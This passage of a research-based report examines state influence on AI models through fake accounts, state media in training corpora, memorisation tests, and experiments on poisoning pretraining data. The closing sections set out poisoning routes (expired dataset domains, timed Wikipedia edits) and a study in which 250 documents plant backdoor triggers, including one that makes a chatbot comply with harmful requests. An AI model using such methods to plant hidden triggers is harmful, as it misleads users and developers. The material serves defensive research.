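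Dek and colleagues attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as business numbers, and many platforms block them. When the team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Much of the difference came from the use of physical SIMs. A fake account that works can therefore cost much more than the list price.

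Account prices also rose on some platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp. The team found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Its explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp show a user's phone number, so an operator targeting Kenya, for example, needs Kenyan numbers, whereas a Facebook account registered anywhere can post about any election. That is plausible, but the buyers could equally be domestic parties or scammers.

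If a platform accepts numbers from anywhere, buyers can choose numbers from the cheapest country, so strict rules in Japan do little to protect that platform. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but continued to sell numbers from other countries. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the index may eventually show whether the law raises British prices.

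At the average prices, 10,000 verifications cost about $1,000 with British numbers and $49,300 with Japanese ones. The higher price could make spam unprofitable, but a government can afford either. If chatbot accounts cost about as much as accounts on X, a few thousand accounts, enough to submit a few thousand ratings, would cost several hundred dollars. Phone verification can still be useful against a state, mainly because numbers from the same batch are evidence that the accounts using them are connected.

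Test purchases can supply that kind of evidence. In a study of Twitter published in 2013, researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers. They used patterns in how each seller registered accounts, such as how it composed usernames, to find other accounts from the same source. The method identified millions of accounts, caught about 95 per cent of the accounts it targeted and wrongly flagged about 58 in every million. After Twitter acted on the results, 90 per cent of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later the share had fallen to 50 per cent because the sellers had adapted, so a defender who relies on this method has to keep buying accounts.

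It also works only on sellers who accept orders from strangers. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, notes that state operators often use their own infrastructure, although he suspects they outsource some work to smaller sellers.

### How researchers found the weak point in email spam

Email spam is the classic case of researchers mapping an entire illicit business and finding the part that was hardest to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months. They followed the links, grouped the shops behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for goods such as medicines, imitation watches and software. They paid for each order with a different prepaid Visa card, so the card records showed which bank had received the money.

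A single spam message could involve many suppliers. In one case, a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link used a domain name from a Russian registrar, a server in China directed visitors to the right address, and a computer in Brazil served the shop's website. The payment page was in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from Chennai ten days after the order.

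For each supplier, Levchenko and colleagues asked how many alternatives existed and how much it would cost to switch. Domain names often cost less than a dollar each in bulk, and about 900 registrars could sell them. Thousands of providers offered hosting, with prices starting at about $30 a month. But few banks would knowingly handle such sales, and just three received the payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods that the spam advertised. Opening a new account took days or weeks, and the old bank could keep part of the seller's past revenue.

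Savage (2013), who worked on the study, explained in a presentation that spammers can replace most of what they use for less than the profit they expect to make, so shutting down their domains and websites is unlikely ever to work. The major exception was merchant accounts, the bank accounts a shop uses to accept card payments.

Companies then put the idea into practice. Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners began to place undercover orders, identify the seller's bank and complain to the card networks. Banks risked fines if they kept the seller as a customer. The shops were run by sales programmes, which also handled payment, while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission, typically 40 per cent of each pharmaceutical sale. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 of these programmes over two years and recorded 429 orders that reached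 a bank and 247 that the sellers refused.

Most of the merchant accounts that drew complaints disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then looked at what happened to the next order:

| What happened next | After complaints (48 accounts) | Without complaints (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The same bank handled it | 10% | 36% |
| A different bank handled it | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

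By this measure, complaints usually forced sellers to change banks but did little overall to close them down. The exception was pirated software, where no further order succeeded for 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages support the finding. In late 2011 one programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all such programmes had shut.

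McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. A large software company pursued every programme that sold its products, and then every new account those programmes opened, so a bank that accepted such a customer could expect trouble within weeks. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough, and the pharmacies made more money and had more ways to adapt.

Some pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics in the card records. About 10 per cent of pharmacy payments were miscategorised when the study began, and close to 70 per cent were in its last two months. Other pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, but this also drove away customers. One spammer complained that only about a tenth of his orders now went through. Two programmes that sold software avoided the problem in a simpler way, by dropping only the products of the company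 that was complaining. Attempts to accept Bitcoin failed, apparently because ordinary customers wanted to pay by card.

Authorities still pressure payment companies. The Federal Trade Commission has brought 46 federal lawsuits against payment processors since 2001, according to Truth in Advertising, a US consumer group.

### Why cutting off payments does not stop a state

A spammer continues as long as expected revenue is greater than cost. Closing the merchant account brings revenue close to zero, and even free domains and hosting can't make up for that. A government pays for an influence operation out of its budget, and continues as long as the political value it places on the result is greater than the cost. The operation doesn't depend on revenue from customers, so banks and card networks have no customer payments to block.

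Defenders can still raise *C*, but the sums are small for a government. They can also reduce *V* by making the operation ineffective, although officials may keep funding a failing campaign if their contractors report impressive numbers.

Companies that sell fake accounts or engagement to governments are more exposed, because they need revenue. But they have largely moved out of the card networks' reach. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tried to trace their ten cryptocurrency payments with help from Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, and could reliably trace only four. The other six passed through services that pool many customers' money. One traceable seller, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over 26 months. Its business peaked in 2024, when many countries held elections, and fell sharply afterwards. European sanctions limit the crypto services that can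 be provided to people and companies in Russia. This could give regulators some leverage over such a seller if they can establish who owns the wallet and which company serves it.

Payment pressure also remains an option against commercial manipulation of AI, for example by firms that sell visibility in chatbot answers, because these firms have paying customers.

Against state operations, the method of the spam studies is more useful than their result. Levchenko and colleagues looked for whatever took spammers longest to replace. What takes a state longest to replace is unlikely to be anything it can buy in bulk. A website with years of genuine readers, a trusted Wikipedia editor or a working relationship with a real magazine takes time and skilled people to establish. Losing one would probably set an operation back further than losing 10,000 phone numbers.

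### Counting removals and estimating what remains

Platforms often publish how many fake accounts they remove. Meta states in its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the EU code on disinformation, that it took action against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. The report also estimates prevalence, which is how many fake accounts remain, expressed here as a share of the people who use Facebook each day.

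| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts Meta acted against | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 1.0 billion | 3% |
| Second | 687 million | 4% |
| Third | 692 million | 4% |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% |

The second-quarter count comes from Meta's evidence to a UK parliamentary committee. The first-quarter count is the year's total of 3.5 billion, reported in PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*, minus the counts for the other three quarters. Social Media Today reported the prevalence for the first two quarters as a share of monthly users, so those figures may not be strictly comparable with the later ones. Facebook had about 2.1 billion daily users at the end of 2023, the last date for which Meta published the number. Five per cent of that would be roughly 100 million accounts.

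Removals fell by about a third between the first and second quarters while prevalence rose, and in the fourth quarter both rose. Removal counts alone don't show whether the problem is getting better or worse, because they rise both when detection improves and when attackers try more often. If a spammer's script opens a million accounts and Facebook deletes them within minutes, the count rises by a million although almost nobody saw them. Blocking the same million during registration would leave the count unchanged, because Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* excludes blocked attempts. The count also includes some harmless accounts, such as a personal profile for a pet.

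Meta told the committee that its systems found 99.9 per cent of these accounts before any user reported them. That figure is a share of the accounts Meta acted against, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. The test purchases come closer to measuring how many fakes a platform finds, and in those tests Facebook removed 39 per cent in five weeks. In December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused the company of failing to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. Meta can still contest the finding.

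To estimate the prevalence of fake accounts, a company draws accounts at random, including ones its software has not flagged, and has reviewers judge each one. If they examine 10,000 accounts and find 500 fakes, the estimate is 5 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level. The sample includes fakes that the software missed, in proportion to their real number, and a burst of failed attempts by attackers does not affect the estimate.

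The estimate still depends on the reviewers' judgement, and a well-maintained state persona may fool them. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent, to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence. If similar models both remove and measure fakes, they may miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

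Prevalence also does not measure the harm that enforcement does to legitimate users. To measure that, Meta publishes precision, the share of its content removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of about 91 per cent on Facebook at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven was a mistake.

Google's figures on search spam show the same difference between counts and prevalence. Google said it discovered 40 billion spam pages a day in 2020, but this is a count of what its crawler found and doesn't show how much spam users saw. It also said that more than 99 per cent of visits from search results in 2019 were free of spam, which is closer to a measure of prevalence. After changing its ranking in March 2024, Google reported 45 per cent less low-quality, unoriginal content in results, but did not say how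 much there had been before.

A measure based on visits suits a search engine, whose users mostly click on the first few results. It is of little use for a training corpus, where unvisited pages also matter. A corpus developer would need to sample documents at random, and could weight each one by its length and how often it is repeated in training. The filters for Olmo 3 discarded more than 200 billion documents, but that number does not measure how much propaganda passed through.

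Random sampling can measure reasonably common material, such as state media that might tilt a model's answers, but it is nearly useless for finding a backdoor. If an attacker had planted 250 documents among the 3.15 billion in the final Olmo 3 mix, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including even one.

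## How much state media is in training corpora

Researchers have searched whole corpora for state media, which is common enough to count directly. Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so these searches cover open corpora made from Common Crawl. The total depends heavily on whether researchers recognise state media by a page's address or by its wording.

### Counting by web address

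Li and colleagues searched for outlets by web address, starting from State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media companies on funding, ownership and editorial control. They found 1,183 addresses for these outlets and extracted every matching page from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, covers 136 countries and divides outlets into controlled ones, such as Russia's RT, and editorially independent ones, such as the BBC.

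Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in mid-2025. State media as a whole, however, fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all English pages, after a peak of about 0.6 per cent in early 2017. Multiplying these figures gives the number of state media pages in every 100,000 English pages:

| Date of crawl | Controlled outlets | Independent outlets |
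|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 140 | about 220 |
| Early 2017 | about 390 | about 200 |
| Mid-2025 | about 180 | about 11 |

Controlled outlets thus make up only slightly more of the English crawl than in 2013, and about half as much as in 2017. The bigger change is that independent outlets have almost disappeared from it. Li and colleagues attribute the first jump in the controlled share, in 2016, to growth in controlled outlets' pages, which more than doubled. They attribute the later rise to publishers blocking crawlers, because independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed much less.

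Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year. Those ratings moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The United States has more English pages in the dataset than any other country, 15.7 million, and 58 per cent of them count as controlled under the 2025 ratings, whereas all of them would have counted as independent a year earlier. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent, so the trend does not depend on the reclassification.

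Li and colleagues counted every page from a "controlled" outlet, whatever its subject, so a counted page does not necessarily contain propaganda. The category includes Al Jazeera and large outlets in Singapore and South Africa, and the dataset's sample articles include a football report from Qatar and a piece about a new album by the singer Davido.

On a particular dispute, the balance between countries' state media may matter more than the total amount. Li and colleagues compared English articles from outlets controlled by Russia and Ukraine, with 215,984 from the Russian side and 4,066 from the Ukrainian side. Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 per cent of the factual statements on most topics related to Crimea. One Russian outlet said that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian outlet said that Russia annexed it. The comparison leaves out private newspapers, news agencies and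 Wikipedia, from which models also learn about Crimea, but many private newspapers are now withdrawing from the crawl.

### Publishers that block crawlers

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers don't have to obey, but the major AI crawlers generally do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable and 710 sites that it considers sources of misinformation. Among the sites that had such a file, 60.0 per cent of the reliable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay off the entire site, against 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the reliable sites did this for Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the misinformation sites.

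Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also looked at archived copies of the files. In September 2023, 23 per cent of the reliable sites blocked an AI crawler, and by May 2025 nearly 60 per cent did. Over the same period, independent state media dropped out of FineWeb. The controlled share of English state media pages was still about 70 per cent at the end of 2023 and passed 80 per cent early in 2024.

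The misinformation sites in this comparison include conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, so they are not a sample of state media. But state outlets have even less reason to block crawlers. When AI companies copy articles, they hurt newspapers that depend on subscriptions but help governments that want to spread their account of events. Waight and colleagues add that state-owned outlets have not faced the financial pressure that led many independent outlets to put up paywalls.

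Blocking does not remove pages from older archives, so a corpus that goes back to 2013 still contains plenty of independent journalism up to about 2023. The gap is widest for recent events. A large company can pay publishers for the missing articles, but an open project that relies on Common Crawl usually can't. This gap arises without any action by an adversary, and propaganda filters do not restore the missing journalism.

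### Small languages

State media is a much larger part of the web in some languages than in English. The table gives figures from Li and colleagues for a selection of languages:

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
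| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

(Most of the remaining pages in Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian come from outlets without a rating.)

A small number of state media pages can make up a large share of a corpus's text in one language. The multilingual corpus has only about 166,000 pages in Uyghur, so roughly 30,000 state media pages make up 17.8 per cent of them. A government could publish that many articles in a year with a modest newsroom, or much faster with a language model. In Russian, which has 699 million pages, the same number would make up less than 0.01 per cent.

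Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other training text and few speakers in other countries.

### Matching the text itself

State media makes up 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages when counted by web address. Waight and colleagues compared wording instead and found a much higher figure. They took two collections of what they call state-coordinated media and searched for matching text in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl with about 189 million Chinese documents. One collection held 530,694 newspaper articles, published between 2012 and 2022, that the researchers had traced to central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

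To compare two documents, they broke each into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated the cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, this is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

Scores range from 0 for documents with nothing in common to 1 for identical documents. Waight and colleagues counted any pair that scored at least 0.2 as a match. That threshold is low because a web page often contains much more than one article. If a page with 10,000 sequences includes an entire 400-sequence script, the score is 400 / √(400 × 10,000), or 0.2. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

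The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate for documents that mentioned football or the weather was close to that average. For documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, it ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the term.

Only 12 per cent of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocked all the known domains would have kept nearly nine in ten of the matches. The true share from official sources is probably higher, because the researchers' list of 3,383 news sites is incomplete. The ten domains with the most matches included the news agency Xinhua and a site owned by the Communist Party's Beijing committee, but also a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels.

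Most matching pages share passages with a scripted article rather than copying all of it, and many have assorted content and no single subject. Waight and colleagues think the main cause is the spread of standard official phrasing across the Chinese internet, and that a lesser cause is the crawling of newspapers that must print government scripts. The 1.64 per cent therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread, not the share of pages that argue for the government. However, the two collections cover only part of what the state publishes, and the match rate was higher when the researchers instead used Xinhua articles and transcripts of the main television news.

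Waight and colleagues also report that the matched documents outnumber those from the Chinese Wikipedia's domain by 41 to one. That ratio understates Wikipedia's presence, because it counts copies of state text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, the ratio was still about 12 to one.

### What commercial models can recite

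ChatGPT and Claude may have been trained on a different selection of pages, and their developers keep that selection secret. However, language models can sometimes reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's continuation with the real ending.

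They divided the edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, by the length of the longer string. A phrase counted as memorised if the result was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could contain up to seven errors. The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases.

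Those numbers are hard to interpret because many of the state phrases are political formulas, such as the one that begins with guidance by Xi Jinping Thought and goes on to the "four consciousnesses" and the "four confidences". A model could have learned such a formula from thousands of pages, including foreign news reports and academic articles that quote it. Waight and colleagues therefore tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripted articles. The models could recite some of these too, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data. The researchers also checked whether the state phrases were easier to guess than the ordinary ones, and found that they were less predictable.

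A model's failure to recite a text is much weaker evidence about whether it was trained on that text than a successful recitation is. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that one model with 6 billion parameters could recite about 1 per cent of its training data. Larger models memorise more, but testers still cannot extract most of the text that any model was trained on.

### Covert networks in Common Crawl

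The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for networks that hide their origin, unlike state media outlets, which publish under their own names. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl had archived only 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site by November 2024, and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages, which makes it easy to crawl. Common Crawl began collecting many more of these pages in November 2024, probably because its software had started to rank the site as more important.

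The increase is steep, but 40,000 pages is small compared with the roughly two billion in a single monthly crawl. Openly state-run outlets account for far more pages. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, although that total counts a page again each time Common Crawl recaptured it. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That goes further than its evidence, because it counted pages in the raw archive, before any developer had filtered them. The prediction is more plausible for subjects with little other coverage and for smaller languages.

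DFRLab could not test whether a model had memorised Pravda articles. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that has not had the later training that makes a chatbot. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Instead, DFRLab gave the model the opening sentences of older texts and looked at what followed:

| Text | Pages or copies in Common Crawl | What the model did |
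|---|---|---|
| RT article of January 2023 with false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced it almost word for word |
| RRN, a news site run by Doppelganger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Did not reproduce it |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Many pages, but no article text in those DFRLab checked | Did not reproduce them |
| Press release for a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War | Readable text on Glassbridge sites | Reproduced it almost word for word |

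Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other labels. Their sites load articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl does not run, so it archived empty templates. The crawler could read the press releases on the same sites because they were ordinary text. The sites' design kept the articles out of the archive by accident, and an operator who knew this could change the template to let them in.

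The Doppelganger pages reached the archive. Meta filters and deduplicates crawled text before training, and DFRLab takes the result as a sign that archiving alone does not get a text into a model. That is right in general, but this test can't show that Meta's filters removed the RRN pages, because the model may have trained on them without memorising any.

The RT result is much firmer, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, specific article almost verbatim by chance. The text was almost certainly in its training data, and may have come from RT's own site or from another site that copied it. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving explains the memorisation, although deduplication should have removed many of the extra captures.

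A model can recite a speech perfectly and still describe it as propaganda when a user asks, so recitation does not establish that the model presents the speech's claims as true. Finding a text in an archive shows that developers could have trained on it, and getting a model to recite it shows that one of them did. To learn whether the text changes answers, researchers have to compare models trained on different data, or at least compare answers across languages whose news media differ.

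### From training text to slanted answers

Waight and colleagues ran such an experiment on Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted newspaper articles, other articles from the state-controlled press on similar topics and dates, and general web pages from CulturaX. They then used the same English examples to train every version to answer questions. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had not been trained on the extra documents.

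After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two sets had a smaller effect in the same direction. Some of the shift therefore came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and some from the government's scripts. The effect carried over to questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and more weakly to other languages, including English.

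The 6,400 articles amount to about 0.2 per cent of the matched documents in CulturaX, but the experiment gave them unusual influence. The model was trained on them last, when text tends to have the most effect, and had little other Chinese text to offset them. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' essay for the political science website Good Authority, advises caution because of the training order. The 80 per cent figure also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

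Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues compared a commercial model's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that judges could not tell which language each question was asked in. Nine research assistants judged answers from GPT-3.5 and chose the one from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

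With language models as judges, the figures for questions about China were 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap. Asking in Chinese also tended to produce more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but had no clear effect on answers about the United States or Britain.

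The gap also appeared with questions people had actually asked. Waight and colleagues took 822 Chinese prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a related sample of political prompts from WildChat, half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. Such texts can carry official phrasing back to the web without any sign of where it came from.

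A difference between languages could have other causes. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China without prompting from the state, and companies may train their models less carefully in Chinese than in English. To see whether media control mattered more widely, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. They asked 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

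The less free a country's press, the more often the local language produced the more favourable answer. In the countries with the freest media, the local language made little difference or produced slightly more critical answers. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about China or the United States in the same languages, so a tendency for some languages to produce more positive text can't alone explain it. However, this is a correlation across 37 countries, and it can't separate the effect of state media from that of censorship.

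Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, so they rely on the combined evidence. That evidence is fairly strong that state control of the media affects commercial models' answers, but weaker on the size of the effect. They also put the same questions to DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company. It answered 99 per cent of them more favourably to China than GPT-4o did, in both Chinese and English. A government seems to get far more uniform results from having authority over a developer than from having its newspapers in a foreign company's training corpus.

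The models tested in the paper were old by the time it was published in May 2026, after almost a year and a half of review. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the commercial tests with newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, added DeepSeek and Grok, and reported on their project website that the findings held. In a new audit of 38 countries with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, answers in the local language were again more favourable to those in power where the media was less free.

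In Good Authority, the researchers repeat that they have no evidence of deliberate influence so far, though they expect governments to try it in future. They also found signs of similar influence in a small study of vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, although the institutions involved had no political message to promote. By contrast, DFRLab considers it almost certain that the Pravda network's operators are targeting language models.

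### Reading state media before answering

Li and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to choose which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They used 720 questions, written in the languages of the countries that claim the territories. The models answered with no documents to read, with Wikipedia articles, or with state media.

One of the measures was the gap between languages:

Δ = (C − N) / N

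*C* is how often answers in the language of the country that controls the territory agree with Wikipedia, and *N* is the average for the other claimants' languages. If answers agree 80 per cent of the time in the controlling country's language and 40 per cent in the others, Δ is 100 per cent. Δ rose above 100 per cent for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, when the only articles retrieved were English-language ones from the country whose language the question was in. With retrieval limited in this way, a Russian speaker and a Ukrainian speaker would get answers based on different governments' accounts.

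When Li and colleagues pooled the state media of all the claimants, the answers became more consistent across languages and Δ fell, but the English answers matched Wikipedia less often than in any other arrangement. Showing a model every government's version thus reduced any one government's advantage without making the answers more accurate, at least as measured against Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a convenient reference but not a neutral one here. Reading Wikipedia articles improved agreement in seven of eight tests, as expected when the correct answers also come from Wikipedia.

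The experiment shows how a model behaves when state media is the only text available to it. Live chatbots, some of which have cited Pravda sites, normally draw on a much wider range of pages.

### Activists who poison openly

Activists as well as states are trying to get bad text into training data. In January 2026, opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, which aims to feed crawlers corrupted text to damage the models trained on it. Futurism repeats a claim from the project that its members work for major US AI companies. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to the idea had gained 46,000 followers since January, and that such groups once got a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's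 AI search summary.

The rabies story reached users through a search summary, so it is probably an example of retrieval, not evidence of damage to a trained model. Most of these activists want models to be less reliable in general, whereas a state usually wants to change a particular answer. The activists also recruit in public, so developers can read their plans and collect samples of their text. However, a covert operator could post on the same forums, and a developer who found the resulting text in a corpus would have trouble telling whether it came from protesters or a state.

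## Experiments on poisoning pretraining data

Researchers test how little planted text is enough to change a model by contaminating training data and training models on it from scratch. They could not learn this by counting state media in a corpus. Training is expensive, so the models in these experiments are much smaller than commercial ones. Researchers have also mostly planted gibberish or brand preferences, which are easier to measure than political narratives.

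### Ways into published datasets

Many early studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could do so through expired web domains and Wikipedia.

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs and copyright make it hard to share the pictures. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. If a site's owner lets the domain lapse, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two datasets with more than 400 million entries each. They bought some expired domains, served no images, and in six months logged more than 800 downloads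 that they could have poisoned. On their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of one dataset. A model trained on the altered dataset mislabelled the picture they had chosen in 60 per cent of the tests.

Developers who train on Wikipedia use copies that the site publishes on fixed dates. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before then keeps the bad edit permanently. The copying software went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have estimated when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. Carlini and colleagues did not edit any articles, but they estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have got changes to 6.5 per cent of English articles into a copy. Most of the other languages they studied were more exposed, with a median of 8.2 per cent and a maximum of 25.3 per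 cent. Blocks and limits on rapid editing would have reduced these numbers in practice.

The researchers searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way and found none. They also warned the maintainers. Six datasets now include a hash for each image, a short code calculated from the file, and the most popular download program can use these hashes to detect changed images. But three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

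Hash checks also throw away good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, probably because many sites had resized or re-encoded them. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch in time from 50 to 90 per cent. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either proposal.

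Expired domains are less of a problem for text corpora such as FineWeb, which distribute the text itself, so every user gets the same copy. But someone who buys an expired domain can still fill it with text before the next crawl.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, as reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which combined ordinary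 text, the trigger and random tokens, among the clean ones.

They measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. If a model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens a probability of *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

An average probability of 1 per cent per token corresponds to a perplexity of 100. Souly and colleagues considered the text visibly damaged if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

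The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the additional clean text.

If attackers needed a fixed share of the corpus, they would have to plant more text for each larger model. The table shows how many documents of the same average length, 1,680 tokens, they would need:

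| Training text | For a 0.1% share | For a 0.001% share | If the number is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 71 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 155,000 | 1,500 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 6 million | 60,000 | 250, if the pattern continues |

Publishing six million documents and getting them past the filters would be a major operation even for a government, but one person could write 250. A fixed number also means that collecting more clean text does not make developers safer.

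The pattern also held for attacks that did not produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, the poisoned examples were in a small fine-tuning set, which someone posting on the web normally cannot reach.

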